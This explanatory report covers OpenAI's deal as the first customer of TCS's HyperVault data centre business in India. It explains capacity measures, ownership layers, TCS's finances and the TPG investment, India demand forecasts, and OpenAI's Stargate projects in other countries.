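# OpenAI as First Customer of TCS's HyperVault Data Centre Business in India

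## The deal in brief, and how data centre capacity is measured and rented

On 18 February 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would become the first customer of HyperVault, the new Indian data centre business of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). The deal begins with 100 megawatts of capacity and could grow to 1 gigawatt, ten times as much. OpenAI (2026) presented it as part of Stargate, its programme to secure data centres for its models, and as the first part of a wider initiative called OpenAI for India. TCS published its own account a day later. In the latest large step, TCS (2026) announced on 5 September 2026 that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad, the capital of the state of Telangana, for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt. TCS did not name OpenAI as a tenant there, and by early December neither company had reported any OpenAI computers running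 in a HyperVault building.

### The parties

OpenAI says more than 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week in February 2026. It can serve them without renting data centre capacity in the country, but it wants to use HyperVault to run its models for them inside India.

TCS is an unusual provider of data centres. It is an IT services firm that writes, runs and maintains software for banks, retailers, manufacturers and governments. It had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*), and its revenue was more than $30 billion in the year to March 2026. Most of that money comes from abroad. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, TCS put India's share of revenue at 6.2%. The firm's main asset has always been its staff, so a business built on land, transformers and cooling plant is a departure.

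TCS is part of the Tata Group, an Indian conglomerate whose businesses include steel, cars, electricity and airlines. N Chandrasekaran chairs both TCS and Tata Sons, the group's holding company. The partnership with OpenAI covers the whole group, since it also includes ChatGPT licences for employees and joint sales to other companies, but the data centres belong to HyperVault alone.

HyperVault AI Data Center Limited dates from 2025 and has its own chief executive, Deepesh Kiran Nanda. TCS shares ownership with TPG, an investment firm that manages private equity and property funds for other people. When they announced the arrangement in November 2025, TCS (2025) expected TPG to end up with between 27.5% and 49% of the company. OpenAI's landlord is therefore a TCS subsidiary with a large outside investor, which will want a return on the buildings regardless of what the Tata Group gains from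 its relationship with OpenAI.

The rupee sums here are given in crore, and one crore is ten million. HyperVault and its partners expect to spend up to Rs 70,000 crore in Hyderabad, which is 700 billion rupees, or $7.4 billion according to The Express Tribune's *India's TCS unit to invest up to $7.4 billion* (2026). That is about 95 rupees to the dollar. Ten months earlier, TCS had equated TPG's promised investment of up to Rs 8,820 crore with $1 billion, or about 88 rupees to the dollar, so dollar figures from different months do not quite match. The Rs 18,000 crore that TCS and TPG pledged between them was worth about $2.0 billion at the older rate and $1.9 billion at the newer one. At either rate, Rs 1,000 crore is a little over $100 million.

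### Why landlords sell megawatts

A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both measure how fast a machine uses electricity. Data centre landlords now charge by power supply, though they once charged by the square foot or by the rack, the cabinet that holds the servers.

AI hardware made floor area a poor guide to cost. A rack of ordinary business servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts. Nvidia's NVL72, a common AI system of 2025, puts 72 processors in one rack and draws roughly 130 kilowatts. Two halls of the same size can therefore differ more than tenfold in the transformer, backup generator and cooling capacity they need, and that equipment makes up most of the landlord's cost. The power supply outlasts the computers. A tenant replaces its chips every few years to newer ones that get more computing from each megawatt, but the hall can deliver only as much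 power as the builder installed equipment for.

One hundred megawatts delivered to racks of that kind would power about 770 of them, or some 55,000 processors, though the numbers would be lower because storage and network equipment also use power. In November 2025, TCS put India's total data centre capacity at about 1.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's first phase equals about 7% of that, and the full gigawatt would equal two thirds.

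Developers budget by the megawatt too. In October 2025 K Krithivasan, TCS's chief executive, estimated that each 150 megawatts would cost about $1 billion, or $6.7 million per megawatt, according to Kotak Neo's *TCS Bets Big on AI Infrastructure with New 1 GW Data Centre*. The Hyderabad ceiling comes to $7.4 million per megawatt if the campus reaches its full size. At either rate, 100 megawatts would cost around $700 million to build. These figures make sense only if they cover just the site, the building and its equipment. The chips, which someone else has to pay for, usually cost several times as much as the building around them.

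### IT load and PUE

Computers are not the only machines in a data centre that use electricity. Pumps, chillers, fans and lights draw power as well, and transformers and batteries lose some on the way. IT load is the power that the computers alone draw. Total facility load is everything that passes the site's main meter. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio between them:

PUE = electricity used by the whole facility ÷ electricity used by its computers

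A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.3 (an illustrative figure, not a forecast for HyperVault), a data centre uses another 30 units of electricity for everything else for every 100 that reach the computers.

The deal's "100 megawatts" can refer to either load. If it is IT load, then at a PUE of 1.3 the site must draw 130 megawatts. If it is the load of the whole facility, the computers get 100 ÷ 1.3, or about 77 megawatts, and OpenAI gets almost a quarter less computing. At the full gigawatt, the two readings differ by 300 megawatts of supply, three times the capacity of the first phase. Neither OpenAI nor TCS specified which load they meant in their February statements. Colocation contracts usually count the power that the landlord delivers to the tenant's racks, so the figure is probably IT load, but that is an inference from industry practice.

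Operators calculate PUE from a year's electricity use, but cables and chillers must handle the hour of highest demand. Cooling uses the most power on hot afternoons, which are common in Hyderabad, so a site with an annual PUE of 1.3 needs a connection of more than 130 megawatts to support 100 megawatts of computers.

PUE can also get worse when a data centre uses less electricity, because it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. Suppose a hall's servers draw 100 megawatts, including 10 for fans, and the rest of the building draws 30. The PUE is 1.30. If liquid cooling cuts fan power by 8 megawatts and the rest of the building still draws 30, total use falls from 130 to 122 megawatts, but the PUE rises to 122 ÷ 92, or 1.33. HyperVault plans to cool its chips with liquid, so anyone who compares its future PUE with that of an older, air-cooled site will need to look at total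 power use as well. Because PUE counts only electricity, a site with a good PUE may still use a lot of water or run on coal power.

### Who owns which layer

An AI data centre consists of layers that different companies can own. The first is the land, followed by the grid connection, meaning the high-voltage line and substation that bring in the power. The next layer is the building and the equipment that conditions the power and removes the heat. The building houses the chips, which are mounted in servers and wired together. The chips run the software, from operating systems up to the AI models.

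In colocation, a landlord supplies everything up to the power socket and the cooling pipe, and the tenant brings the computers. A cloud provider also owns the computers and rents out their use, by the hour or under contracts that run for years. A company that builds its own data centre owns both the facility and the computers.

| Layer | Colocation | Cloud service | Self-build |
|---|---|---|---|
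| Land | Landlord | Cloud provider | The company itself |
| Grid connection | Utility owns the lines; landlord arranges and pays for the site's supply | Utility and cloud provider, in the same way | Utility and the company, in the same way |
| Building | Landlord | Cloud provider | The company itself |
| Power and cooling equipment | Landlord | Cloud provider | The company itself |
| Chips and servers | Tenant | Cloud provider | The company itself |
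| Software | Tenant | Provider runs the platform; customer brings its programs and data | The company itself |

Real projects combine arrangements from different columns. A cloud provider may rent halls from a colocation landlord, fill them with its own chips and sell the computing to an AI developer. The developer then depends on both companies but may have a contract with only one. Liquid cooling also divides responsibility within the hall, because the metal plates that sit on the chips come with the tenant's servers, while the pipes that feed them belong to the building. Landlord and tenant have to agree on where each one's equipment ends and who pays for leaks.

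A large colocation tenant typically signs for ten years or more. It pays a monthly rent for each kilowatt it reserves, whether or not it uses it, plus a charge for metered electricity. The developer can borrow from a bank against that rent, which is why a first customer matters so much and why the trade calls such a tenant an anchor customer. HyperVault intends to fund itself partly with debt, so the quality of its first lease will affect how cheaply it can build. The lease leaves the tenant with the risk that its chips go out of date and the landlord with the risk that the tenant stops paying.

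HyperVault began as a colocation business. The summary in *Earnings call transcript*, which covers TCS's October 2025 results call, describes a colocation-based model for Indian and global clients, and TCS wrote the next month that AI data centres exist to host customers' own hardware. On HyperVault's product page, however, TCS describes data centre infrastructure as the start of a path that should "evolve toward active compute-led services over time". This means HyperVault may one day own chips and rent out their use, which would move it from the colocation column of the table towards the cloud column and multiply the capital it needs.

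Colocation is therefore the natural guess for OpenAI's 100 megawatts, but the companies have not confirmed it. In their February statements, they did not say who will buy or own the chips. The trade publication DataCenterNews Asia Pacific noted at the time that they had also not disclosed the financial terms, sites, construction timetable or technology suppliers.

### From announcement to operation

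Between a press release and a working data centre lie several stages, and news reports often run them together. In rough order:

1. In an announcement, companies tell the public what they intend. The press release does not by itself oblige anyone to build or to pay.
2. In a memorandum of understanding, two parties, often a developer and a state government, write their intentions down and sign them. Most memoranda leave both sides free to walk away.
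3. Under a binding lease, the tenant owes rent on a stated capacity for a stated number of years, usually from the day the landlord hands it over.
4. The developer gets the land, by purchase, by long lease or by allotment from the state.
5. Public authorities grant the permits: environmental clearance, building approval, fire safety, permission to run diesel generators.
6. The utility agrees to a grid connection of a stated size and then builds it. The agreement can precede the first electricity by years.
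7. Construction starts with groundworks and ends with tests of the power and cooling under full load.
8. In operation, the tenant's computers draw power and the landlord collects rent. Large sites get there hall by hall, so a campus can be in operation and under construction at once.

Projects do not always move along this scale in order. Some developers buy land years before they have a tenant. HyperVault did the reverse, at least in Hyderabad, where it announced the land more than six months after it announced OpenAI as a customer.

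Hyderabad also shows how the stages get confused. Times of Oman's *TCS-HyperVault signs MoU with Telangana for Rs 70,000 crore AI data centre* (2026) put the project at the memorandum stage and the site at more than 250 acres. TCS wrote that HyperVault had "secured" 264 acres, which suggests the land stage. Both can be right, since a memorandum with the state may come with an allotment of land, but "secured" doesn't specify whether HyperVault has bought, leased or only reserved the site.

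The 264 acres are for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, which TCS will build in phases "in line with customer demand". HyperVault can therefore have enough land for a gigawatt without having committed to build that much capacity. TCS and TPG agreed to invest up to Rs 18,000 crore over several years, subject to regulatory approvals and other conditions. This agreement is firmer than a stated intention, but still far from money already spent on construction.

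The February deal's stage is harder to determine than the Hyderabad land's. TCS wrote that HyperVault and OpenAI "have agreed to a multi-year partnership", which goes beyond a statement of intent. But no rent, term or start date has been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI already owes HyperVault anything, and cannot confidently place the deal at the binding lease stage.

TCS told investors in October 2025 to expect revenue 18 to 24 months after kick-off, according to the trade outlet People Matters. The date of the first rent therefore depends on what counts as kick-off. If it was that announcement, the rent would arrive between April and October 2027. For a building on the Hyderabad land, counted from September 2026, it would arrive between March and September 2028.

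## How TCS entered the data centre business, October 2025 to January 2026

### High profits, little growth

When TCS turned to data centres in October 2025, it was very profitable but had almost stopped growing. Revenue for the quarter to September was Rs 65,799 crore, or $7.5 billion. At constant exchange rates, that was 0.8% more than in the previous quarter and 3.3% less than a year earlier, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*. Business outside India had grown by only 0.7% in the year to March 2025. Headcount fell by 19,755 in three months, to 593,314, partly because TCS was dismissing mid-level and senior staff it could not find new roles for.

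TCS's profits came from a business that needed very little capital. It kept 25.2% of its revenue as operating profit, before severance costs, and generated $1.4 billion of free cash in a single quarter. Its policy is to return most of its free cash to shareholders. Its return on equity, a year's profit divided by the money shareholders have in the business, was 51%. At the Analyst Day in December, finance chief Samir Seksaria put the average for six close competitors at 23.6% (TCS, 2025). Because TCS's return was already so high, almost anything it could buy or build would lower it.

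Investors also worried about AI. Outsourcing firms have traditionally charged for their staff's effort, so a tool that writes or tests code faster can reduce what they charge. On the October results call, an HSBC analyst asked whether AI was already reducing what TCS earned from software development, and K Krithivasan, the chief executive, replied that demand had not changed much. In January 2026, Keith Bachman of BMO asked about price cuts when contracts were renewed. Krithivasan answered that customers had always expected productivity gains, perhaps 10% to 15% over a contract, and that TCS usually made up the revenue by taking on more work. But he had also told the December audience that staff should offer customers AI first "even if it is going to cannibalize our revenue". By the end of December, TCS's own AI services were bringing in $1.8 billion a year and growing fast, but they made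 up only about 6% of TCS's revenue.

TCS's executives repeatedly pointed out that rent from a data centre doesn't depend on how many hours anyone works. They usually called this income "annuity revenue".

### The October plan

TCS's board approved a data centre subsidiary on 9 October 2025. On that evening's results call, Krithivasan set a target of 1 gigawatt within five to seven years (TCS, *Earnings Conference Call*, 2025). TCS would build in phases, spread its spending evenly and speed up if demand grew faster. It would fund the work with equity, debt and money from outside partners.

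The Week's *TCS announces 1-GW data centre plan with USD 6.5 bln investment* (2025) gave the total that most people remember, $6.5 billion. An analyst on the call, Nitin Padmanabhan of Investec, got that number by rounding down from Krithivasan's rate of $1 billion for every 150 megawatts, and Krithivasan did not correct him.

The HSBC analyst, Yogesh Aggarwal, pointed out that a gigawatt elsewhere costs almost $20 billion. Krithivasan replied in part that TCS would provide only the "passive components" and leave the computers to its tenants, as in any colocation business. He hoped to let the space to AI companies, the Indian government, Indian businesses and hyperscalers (companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run very large cloud data centres).

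His main reason for the move was a shortage of data centre capacity. By TCS's count, India had 1.2 gigawatts, demand could grow almost tenfold in five to six years, and developers had committed to only 5 or 6 gigawatts. The second reason was that leasing to hyperscalers would strengthen TCS's ties with them, since they already buy its services and sell their own alongside it. Other Tata companies also deal in electricity, property, construction management and telecoms, all of which a data centre needs. Mangesh Sathe, TCS's strategy chief, later added that the company could sell what it learned to data centre builders abroad, without owning buildings there.

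It was less clear how much demand TCS had secured. Krithivasan told one analyst that the choice rested partly on "the demand commitment we could get". When another analyst brought up the phrase a few minutes later, he replied, "I did not say demand commitment", and spoke only of conversations with customers. A Kotak analyst asked whether TCS had a tie-up with a consortium such as Stargate, but Seksaria did not name a tenant. OpenAI made the Stargate connection public four months later.

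TCS held a second call on 31 October, two days after incorporating HyperVault, solely to explain the data centre plan, and also published that transcript (TCS, 2025). Deepesh Kiran Nanda, HyperVault's future chief executive, who had worked at Tata Power and GE, appeared as a "subject matter expert". Each phase would be 100 to 200 megawatts. An anchor customer, either an AI company or a hyperscaler, would take most or all of each phase, and businesses or government bodies could rent the rest. Construction would take 18 months once HyperVault had land.

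Nanda also promised that HyperVault would build nothing on speculation. Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak, who chaired the call, said that hyperscalers in India pick a location early but sign a firm contract only when all the approvals are in place. A developer that waits for a contract before it builds may therefore find that customers won't sign until it has its permits. Saluja asked whether TCS already had a firm contract, and Nanda cited only "active interest" and inbound enquiries. Three weeks later Krithivasan softened the promise, telling the news agency PTI that some of the investment would run ahead of demand (The Free Press Journal, *India's Largest IT Services Company TCS Announces Tie-Up With Private Equity Major*, 2025).

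### What $6.5 million per megawatt can buy

An investment of $6.5 billion for 1,000 megawatts works out to $6.5 million per megawatt. On 31 October Nanda gave a lower figure of about Rs 45 crore per megawatt for a mostly liquid-cooled data centre, or $5.1 million at that autumn's exchange rate. He left out interest during construction, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody on the call reconciled the two figures.

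Either figure is plausible for an Indian building without computers. The consultancy Turner & Townsend compares construction costs in 52 markets, and IBEF's *India among top data centre markets; Mumbai costs among lowest globally* (2025) gives its result for Mumbai as $6.64 per watt, the second cheapest of all. A dollar per watt is a million dollars per megawatt, so the two scales read alike. That index covers ordinary air-cooled data centres. In the United States liquid cooling adds 7% to 10%, according to Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* (2025). If the same premium applied in Mumbai, the cost would be a little over $7 million per megawatt, which makes TCS's October figure look slightly optimistic. (The later Hyderabad plan, at up to Rs 70,000 crore for a gigawatt, is closer to it.)

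A data centre costs far more when the computers are included. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest American AI data centres using satellite images and permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware.

| Data centre | Million dollars per megawatt | Computers included |
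|---|---|---|
| HyperVault, October total | 6.5 | No |
| HyperVault, Nanda's figure | about 5.1 | No |
| Mumbai, air-cooled | 6.6 | No |
| Atlanta, air-cooled | 9.9 | No |
| Silicon Valley, air-cooled | 13.3 | No |
| Large US AI site, without IT hardware (Epoch AI) | 14 | No |
| Large US AI site, complete (Epoch AI) | 44 | Yes |

Even if HyperVault got its land and buildings for free and spent the whole $6.5 million per megawatt on hardware, it could equip less than a quarter of its capacity. Cheap Indian construction can't close that gap, because the chips are not cheaper in India. Measuring capacity by total facility power instead of IT load doesn't close it either, since Epoch AI's figure is still close to $30 billion per gigawatt. Newer equipment costs even more. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimated in 2026 that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems would cost up to $47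 billion, including $32 billion for 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

The October budget is therefore enough only if somebody else supplies the computers, as Krithivasan said the client would. On Epoch AI's figures, a tenant using 100 megawatts would need about $3 billion of hardware, in a building that costs HyperVault $650 million. In a later Epoch AI model, owning and running a large American AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, more than the one-time $6.5 million per megawatt that HyperVault planned to spend.

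### The agreement with TPG

TPG joined as the outside partner on 20 November 2025. TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025) gave the stock exchanges the main terms. TCS, HyperVault and a Singapore company that belongs to TPG had signed two contracts, one to buy new shares and one on how the shareholders would run the company together.

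TCS and TPG agreed to invest up to Rs 18,000 crore in HyperVault, in instalments over several years. TCS contributes 51%, up to Rs 9,180 crore, and TPG contributes 49%, up to Rs 8,820 crore. Both will invest less if HyperVault builds less. They receive new HyperVault shares in return, so TCS is not selling any of its existing holding.

TPG supplies 49% of the money but may end up with as little as 27.5% of the company. The convertible preference shares probably explain this. A preference share ranks ahead of ordinary shares for dividends and, if the company fails, for whatever remains after lenders are repaid. These shares are "compulsorily" convertible, so they must eventually turn into ordinary shares, and the holder cannot ask for the money back as a lender could. TCS has not published the formula that determines how many ordinary shares each one becomes. At the Analyst Day, Seksaria spoke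 of a "variable return with the private equity partner" that would let TCS lock in higher returns for itself. This most likely means that TPG's stake shrinks as HyperVault does better.

TPG's return depends heavily on the size of its final stake. Suppose the partners pay in the full Rs 18,000 crore and the shares are later worth twice that, Rs 36,000 crore. A 49% stake would be worth Rs 17,640 crore, double TPG's investment. A 27.5% stake would be worth Rs 9,900 crore, a gain of only 12%, while TCS would have nearly tripled its money. At 27.5%, TPG breaks even only once the shares are worth about Rs 32,100 crore, so it is unlikely to have accepted the bottom of the range unless that stake applied only if HyperVault was very successful, or TPG also received good preference dividends along the way.

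TPG made its first payment in March 2026. It paid Rs 199 crore for an initial 49% stake, and almost 99% of the money bought two classes of convertible preference shares, according to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026).

Neither TCS nor TPG may transfer its shares for three years, except to an affiliate, so early tenants and lenders know who will own HyperVault during that period. TCS appoints the majority of the board. TPG may appoint up to two directors, but loses that right if its holding falls below an agreed level. The contract also includes protections for the minority shareholder and ways for investors to exit later, but TCS gave no details of them. HyperVault is the exclusive vehicle for TCS's data centre business in India, with some exceptions that TCS did not list. Without that clause, TCS could put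 its best tenant in a building it owned outright and leave TPG with a stake only in the rest of the business.

### Debt on top

Some reports mistook the Rs 18,000 crore for the cost of the whole project. Bar & Bench's *AZB, CAM, Latham act on TCS securing ₹9,000 crore investment from TPG*, for example, described HyperVault as an Rs 18,000 crore initiative with plans for up to 1.2 gigawatts. At that capacity, the cost would be Rs 15 crore per megawatt, which is a third of Nanda's figure and too little to build a data centre.

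The Rs 18,000 crore is equity only. TPG's law firm, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), put the equity at around $2 billion and estimated a further $4 billion to $5 billion of debt. The total of $6 billion to $7 billion, about 70% of which would be borrowed, fits the October plan. Krithivasan also told PTI that lenders would provide the rest of the money, and said TCS wanted no other equity partner.

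Borrowing on that scale raises both the potential rewards and the risks. On 31 October Seksaria said he expected each phase to earn a return in the "mid to high teens". In a simplified pre-tax example, a building earns 15% a year on its full cost, and lenders supply 70% of that cost at an illustrative 9% interest rate. Interest takes 6.3 percentage points of the 15, leaving 8.7 for the owners, who earn 29% on the 30% they put in. If the building is half empty and earns 7%, the owners earn just over 2%. A long lease from an anchor customer mainly protects HyperVault against low returns from empty space.

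### How much capacity India will need

The case for HyperVault rests on TCS's forecast in November that India's data centre capacity would grow from about 1.5 gigawatts to more than 10 by 2030. Business Recorder's *TCS's $7bn India data centre bet raises questions over returns, fit* (2025) noted that the property consultancy Colliers expected only 4.5 gigawatts by then. Converge Digest gave the Colliers range as 3.5 to 4.5 gigawatts and added a forecast from ICRA, an Indian rating agency, of 2.5 gigawatts by the year to March 2028. Knight Frank's *India data centre market update 2025* and KPMG's *India data centre opportunity* (2026) later surveyed the market.

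| Source | Existing capacity | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| TCS, 9 October 2025 | 1.2 GW | Demand up almost tenfold in 5–6 years |
| TCS, 20 November 2025 | 1.5 GW | Over 10 GW by 2030 |
| TCS, 17 December 2025 | 1.7 GW | Demand of 10–12 GW by 2030 |
| Colliers, 2025 | Not given | 3.5–4.5 GW by 2030 |
| ICRA, 2025 | Not given | 2.5 GW by the year to March 2028 |
| Knight Frank, end of 2025 | Over 1.6 GW | 322 MW under construction, 8.3 GW in long-term pipelines |
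| KPMG, 2026 | About 1.9 GW | Another 4.5 GW over five years |

TCS's figure for India's existing capacity rose by 0.5 gigawatts in ten weeks. That is more than Knight Frank found under construction in the whole country, so most of the increase must come from a change of source. The outlooks differ partly because they measure different things. In October and December, TCS spoke of demand, which can exceed what developers build, to a landlord's benefit. In November, it forecast capacity, and that forecast directly conflicts with Colliers's.

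TCS's forecast requires capacity to grow by 46% a year, from 1.5 to 10 gigawatts in five years. Knight Frank found growth of around 30% a year over the previous five years, and at that rate capacity would reach about 6 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Colliers' upper figure would require about 25% a year. The sharp acceleration that TCS's forecast needs had not yet begun at the end of 2025, when only 322 megawatts were under construction and the 8.3 gigawatts in long-term pipelines were mostly intentions.

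Under any of these forecasts, demand would grow enough to fill HyperVault's gigawatt, but HyperVault has to compete for that demand. When TCS announced its plan, Reliance had already announced 3 gigawatts in Gujarat, and Adani had announced 1 gigawatt with the American operator EdgeConneX. Those two projects and HyperVault add up to 5 gigawatts, more than all the growth that Colliers expected. Asked about the competition, Sathe said that no single company could afford to dominate the market. He also said that a market growing several times over had room for everyone, which assumes that TCS's own forecast is right.

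### Doubts about returns and fit

TCS shares fell by as much as 1.5% the day after the October announcement. Karan Uppal of the broker PhillipCapital expected return ratios to fall as TCS moved into a capital-intensive business, Business Recorder reported. Analysts at BOBCaps called the plan "negatively surprising" and guessed that its return on equity would be in the teens. Jefferies saw little overlap with IT services, but JM Financial welcomed TCS's willingness to use its balance sheet. Most brokers left the data centres out of their valuations for now, according to Business Today (2025).

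Seksaria conceded on the October call that the new business would have a low return on equity, but said the effect on TCS as a whole would be small. In December he put TCS's outlay at no more than $1 billion over seven years, which matches its Rs 9,180 crore share of the equity. A rough calculation supports his October claim. In autumn 2025 TCS was earning profit at a rate of about Rs 51,600 crore a year, and its 51% return on equity implies shareholders' equity of roughly Rs 101,000 crore. If TCS added the whole Rs 9,180 crore at once and earned 15% on it, the group's return would drop from 51% to about 48%, still twice the average of its competitors.

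That answer covers the equity but not the loans. TCS controls HyperVault, so HyperVault's debt will appear in TCS's consolidated accounts even if the lenders have no claim on TCS. TCS had total debt of Rs 10,932 crore in November 2025, according to Shinde's *TPG to pump $1 billion into TCS data centre business HyperVault*. HyperVault plans to borrow $4 billion to $5 billion, more than three times as much.

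The doubt about whether HyperVault fits with the rest of TCS is harder to answer with numbers. Krithivasan told a Nuvama analyst in October that he did not expect overseas customers, who bring in nearly all of TCS's revenue, to host their systems in India. If he is right, most of TCS's existing clients will never use HyperVault. At the Analyst Day, Arup Roy of the research firm Gartner asked where the synergy was, given that the venture was "completely opposite to the asset-light DNA" of TCS. Seksaria answered that an anchor tenant would bring TCS other business too, and that Tata companies could help with power, cooling and connectivity. Saluja had already challenged the first argument, pointing out that the people who lease buildings for a hyperscaler are not the people who run its partnership with TCS. Sathe replied that the top leaders on both sides were handling the talks.

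The second argument is also weaker than it sounds. Nanda said in October that Tata companies would have to bid for HyperVault's contracts like anyone else. This protects TPG, which has no reason to overpay another part of the Tata Group, but it means HyperVault gets little from the group that a rival couldn't buy.

By January 2026 TCS had still not announced a tenant. In December Aarthi Subramanian, the chief operating officer, had named OpenAI as one of several new technology partners, but not as a data centre customer. In TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2026), the transcript of the call on 12 January, Krithivasan reported "good progress" in talks with prospective clients. Seksaria said TCS would announce an anchor customer, build to its requirements over about 18 months, and only then collect revenue, so the wait he had described in October would not start until TCS had a customer.

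## How OpenAI's Stargate programme spread abroad and reached India

### From a company to a label

OpenAI, which TCS announced as HyperVault's anchor customer in February 2026, had spent the previous year signing up data centres under the name Stargate. The name originally referred only to the Stargate Project, a new company that OpenAI and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, announced on 21 January 2025. The company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. The other two initial shareholders were Oracle, the American software and cloud company, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, according to SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025).

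By September, when OpenAI (2025) announced five more American sites, it was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform". It counted nearly 7 gigawatts as part of Stargate, including projects with CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and was not an initial shareholder. OpenAI aimed to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025. That is $50 million per megawatt, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for a complete American AI data centre, so the $500 billion must include the chips, unlike HyperVault's budget.

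The joint company may have done little. The Financial News' *U.S. AI Data Center Project 'Stargate' Still Not Up and Running* (2026) cites a February 2026 report by the tech outlet The Information that the project had stalled for more than a year because its partners disagreed. Yet two months later, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at seven American sites, with a combined capacity of more than 9 gigawatts planned. The partners most likely went ahead under separate contracts instead of through the joint company.

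Those contracts vary. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe put up the buildings and Oracle owns the chips. In Milam County, also in Texas, a SoftBank subsidiary is building the site and SoftBank will own the chips. OpenAI uses the computing at both sites, but they have little else in common. One can therefore infer very little from the Stargate name about who pays for a project, who owns it, or whether anyone has signed a lease. OpenAI also applied the name to HyperVault, but did not mention any money from SoftBank, Oracle or MGX.

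### The offer to other countries

OpenAI took Stargate abroad in May 2025 with a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) wrote that many governments had asked for "their own Stargates", and that it wanted to start with ten projects, each in coordination with the US government.

OpenAI would help a country get data centres on its own soil and supply a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and public services. It would also put money into a national start-up fund, alongside local investors. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide. OpenAI did not say who would pay for the local data centres. In the cases that followed, the local partner was usually expected to build and own them.

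A host country would gain computing power within its borders and some influence over how its citizens and companies use it. OpenAI would gain capacity that others largely finance, access to a national market and goodwill in Washington. It presented the programme as "democratic AI", an alternative to authoritarian AI. The first deal also gave the American government concrete benefits. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in exchange for Nvidia chips and other US technology, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

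### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati project is the largest abroad and the furthest along. In May 2025, G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, took the lead on a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, as described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). OpenAI's part is a 1-gigawatt cluster. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

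Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. By September, according to Reuters' sources, Emirati officials were planning to spread the rest of the 5 gigawatts across the country and put some of it underground. The sources expected the first phase to continue, with added protection against drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

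In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still put the running capacity at zero. It projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. The December date deserves some caution because Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site was a year old and predated the attacks. OpenAI shows no sign of leaving. It signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi that autumn on energy, investment and public services, according to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026).

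### Norway and the United Kingdom

OpenAI's two European projects both depended on Nscale, a British start-up that builds data centres and rents out the chips inside them. In Narvik, in the far north of Norway, Nscale and the industrial group Aker planned a 230-megawatt site with 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and hoped to add another 290 megawatts. OpenAI had not committed to any of it, but wrote in *Introducing Stargate Norway* that it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a buyer of the site's computing. OpenAI was to take about half of the capacity, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*.

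OpenAI never signed, and in April 2026 Microsoft, already a large customer at Narvik, agreed to rent 30,000 more chips there, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that OpenAI now intends to get its computing in Norway through Microsoft.

The buildings are still under construction. In August, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* reported none in operation and projected 92 megawatts by the end of the year. The contractor Hent has since signed a contract for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still called OpenAI a customer of the site, though it is at most an indirect one, through Microsoft.

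The British plan was vaguer from the start. In September 2025 OpenAI said it would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, but gave no figure in megawatts (*Introducing Stargate UK*, 2025). At the power draw of Nvidia's NVL72 racks, 8,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts and 31,000 would need about 56.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026 and said it would go ahead once regulation and energy costs allowed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also pointed to another motive, that OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before going public. Both motives are plausible, but British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, so energy costs alone do not explain the pause. OpenAI also seems to have prepared little. According to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian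 finds* (Stan, 2026), it apparently had not visited a key site before announcing the plan.

### South Korea

In October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and SK, two Korean conglomerates, to supply memory chips and expand data centre capacity in Korea. The initial building plans were small, with two data centres of 20 megawatts each. OpenAI was to develop them in joint ventures with Samsung SDS and SK Telecom, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Accelerates Collaboration with Samsung and SK*. In February 2026 South Korea's science minister told parliament that the companies were preparing to start construction in March, but SK Telecom said its project was still under negotiation (China Daily's *Minister* (2026), a Reuters report).

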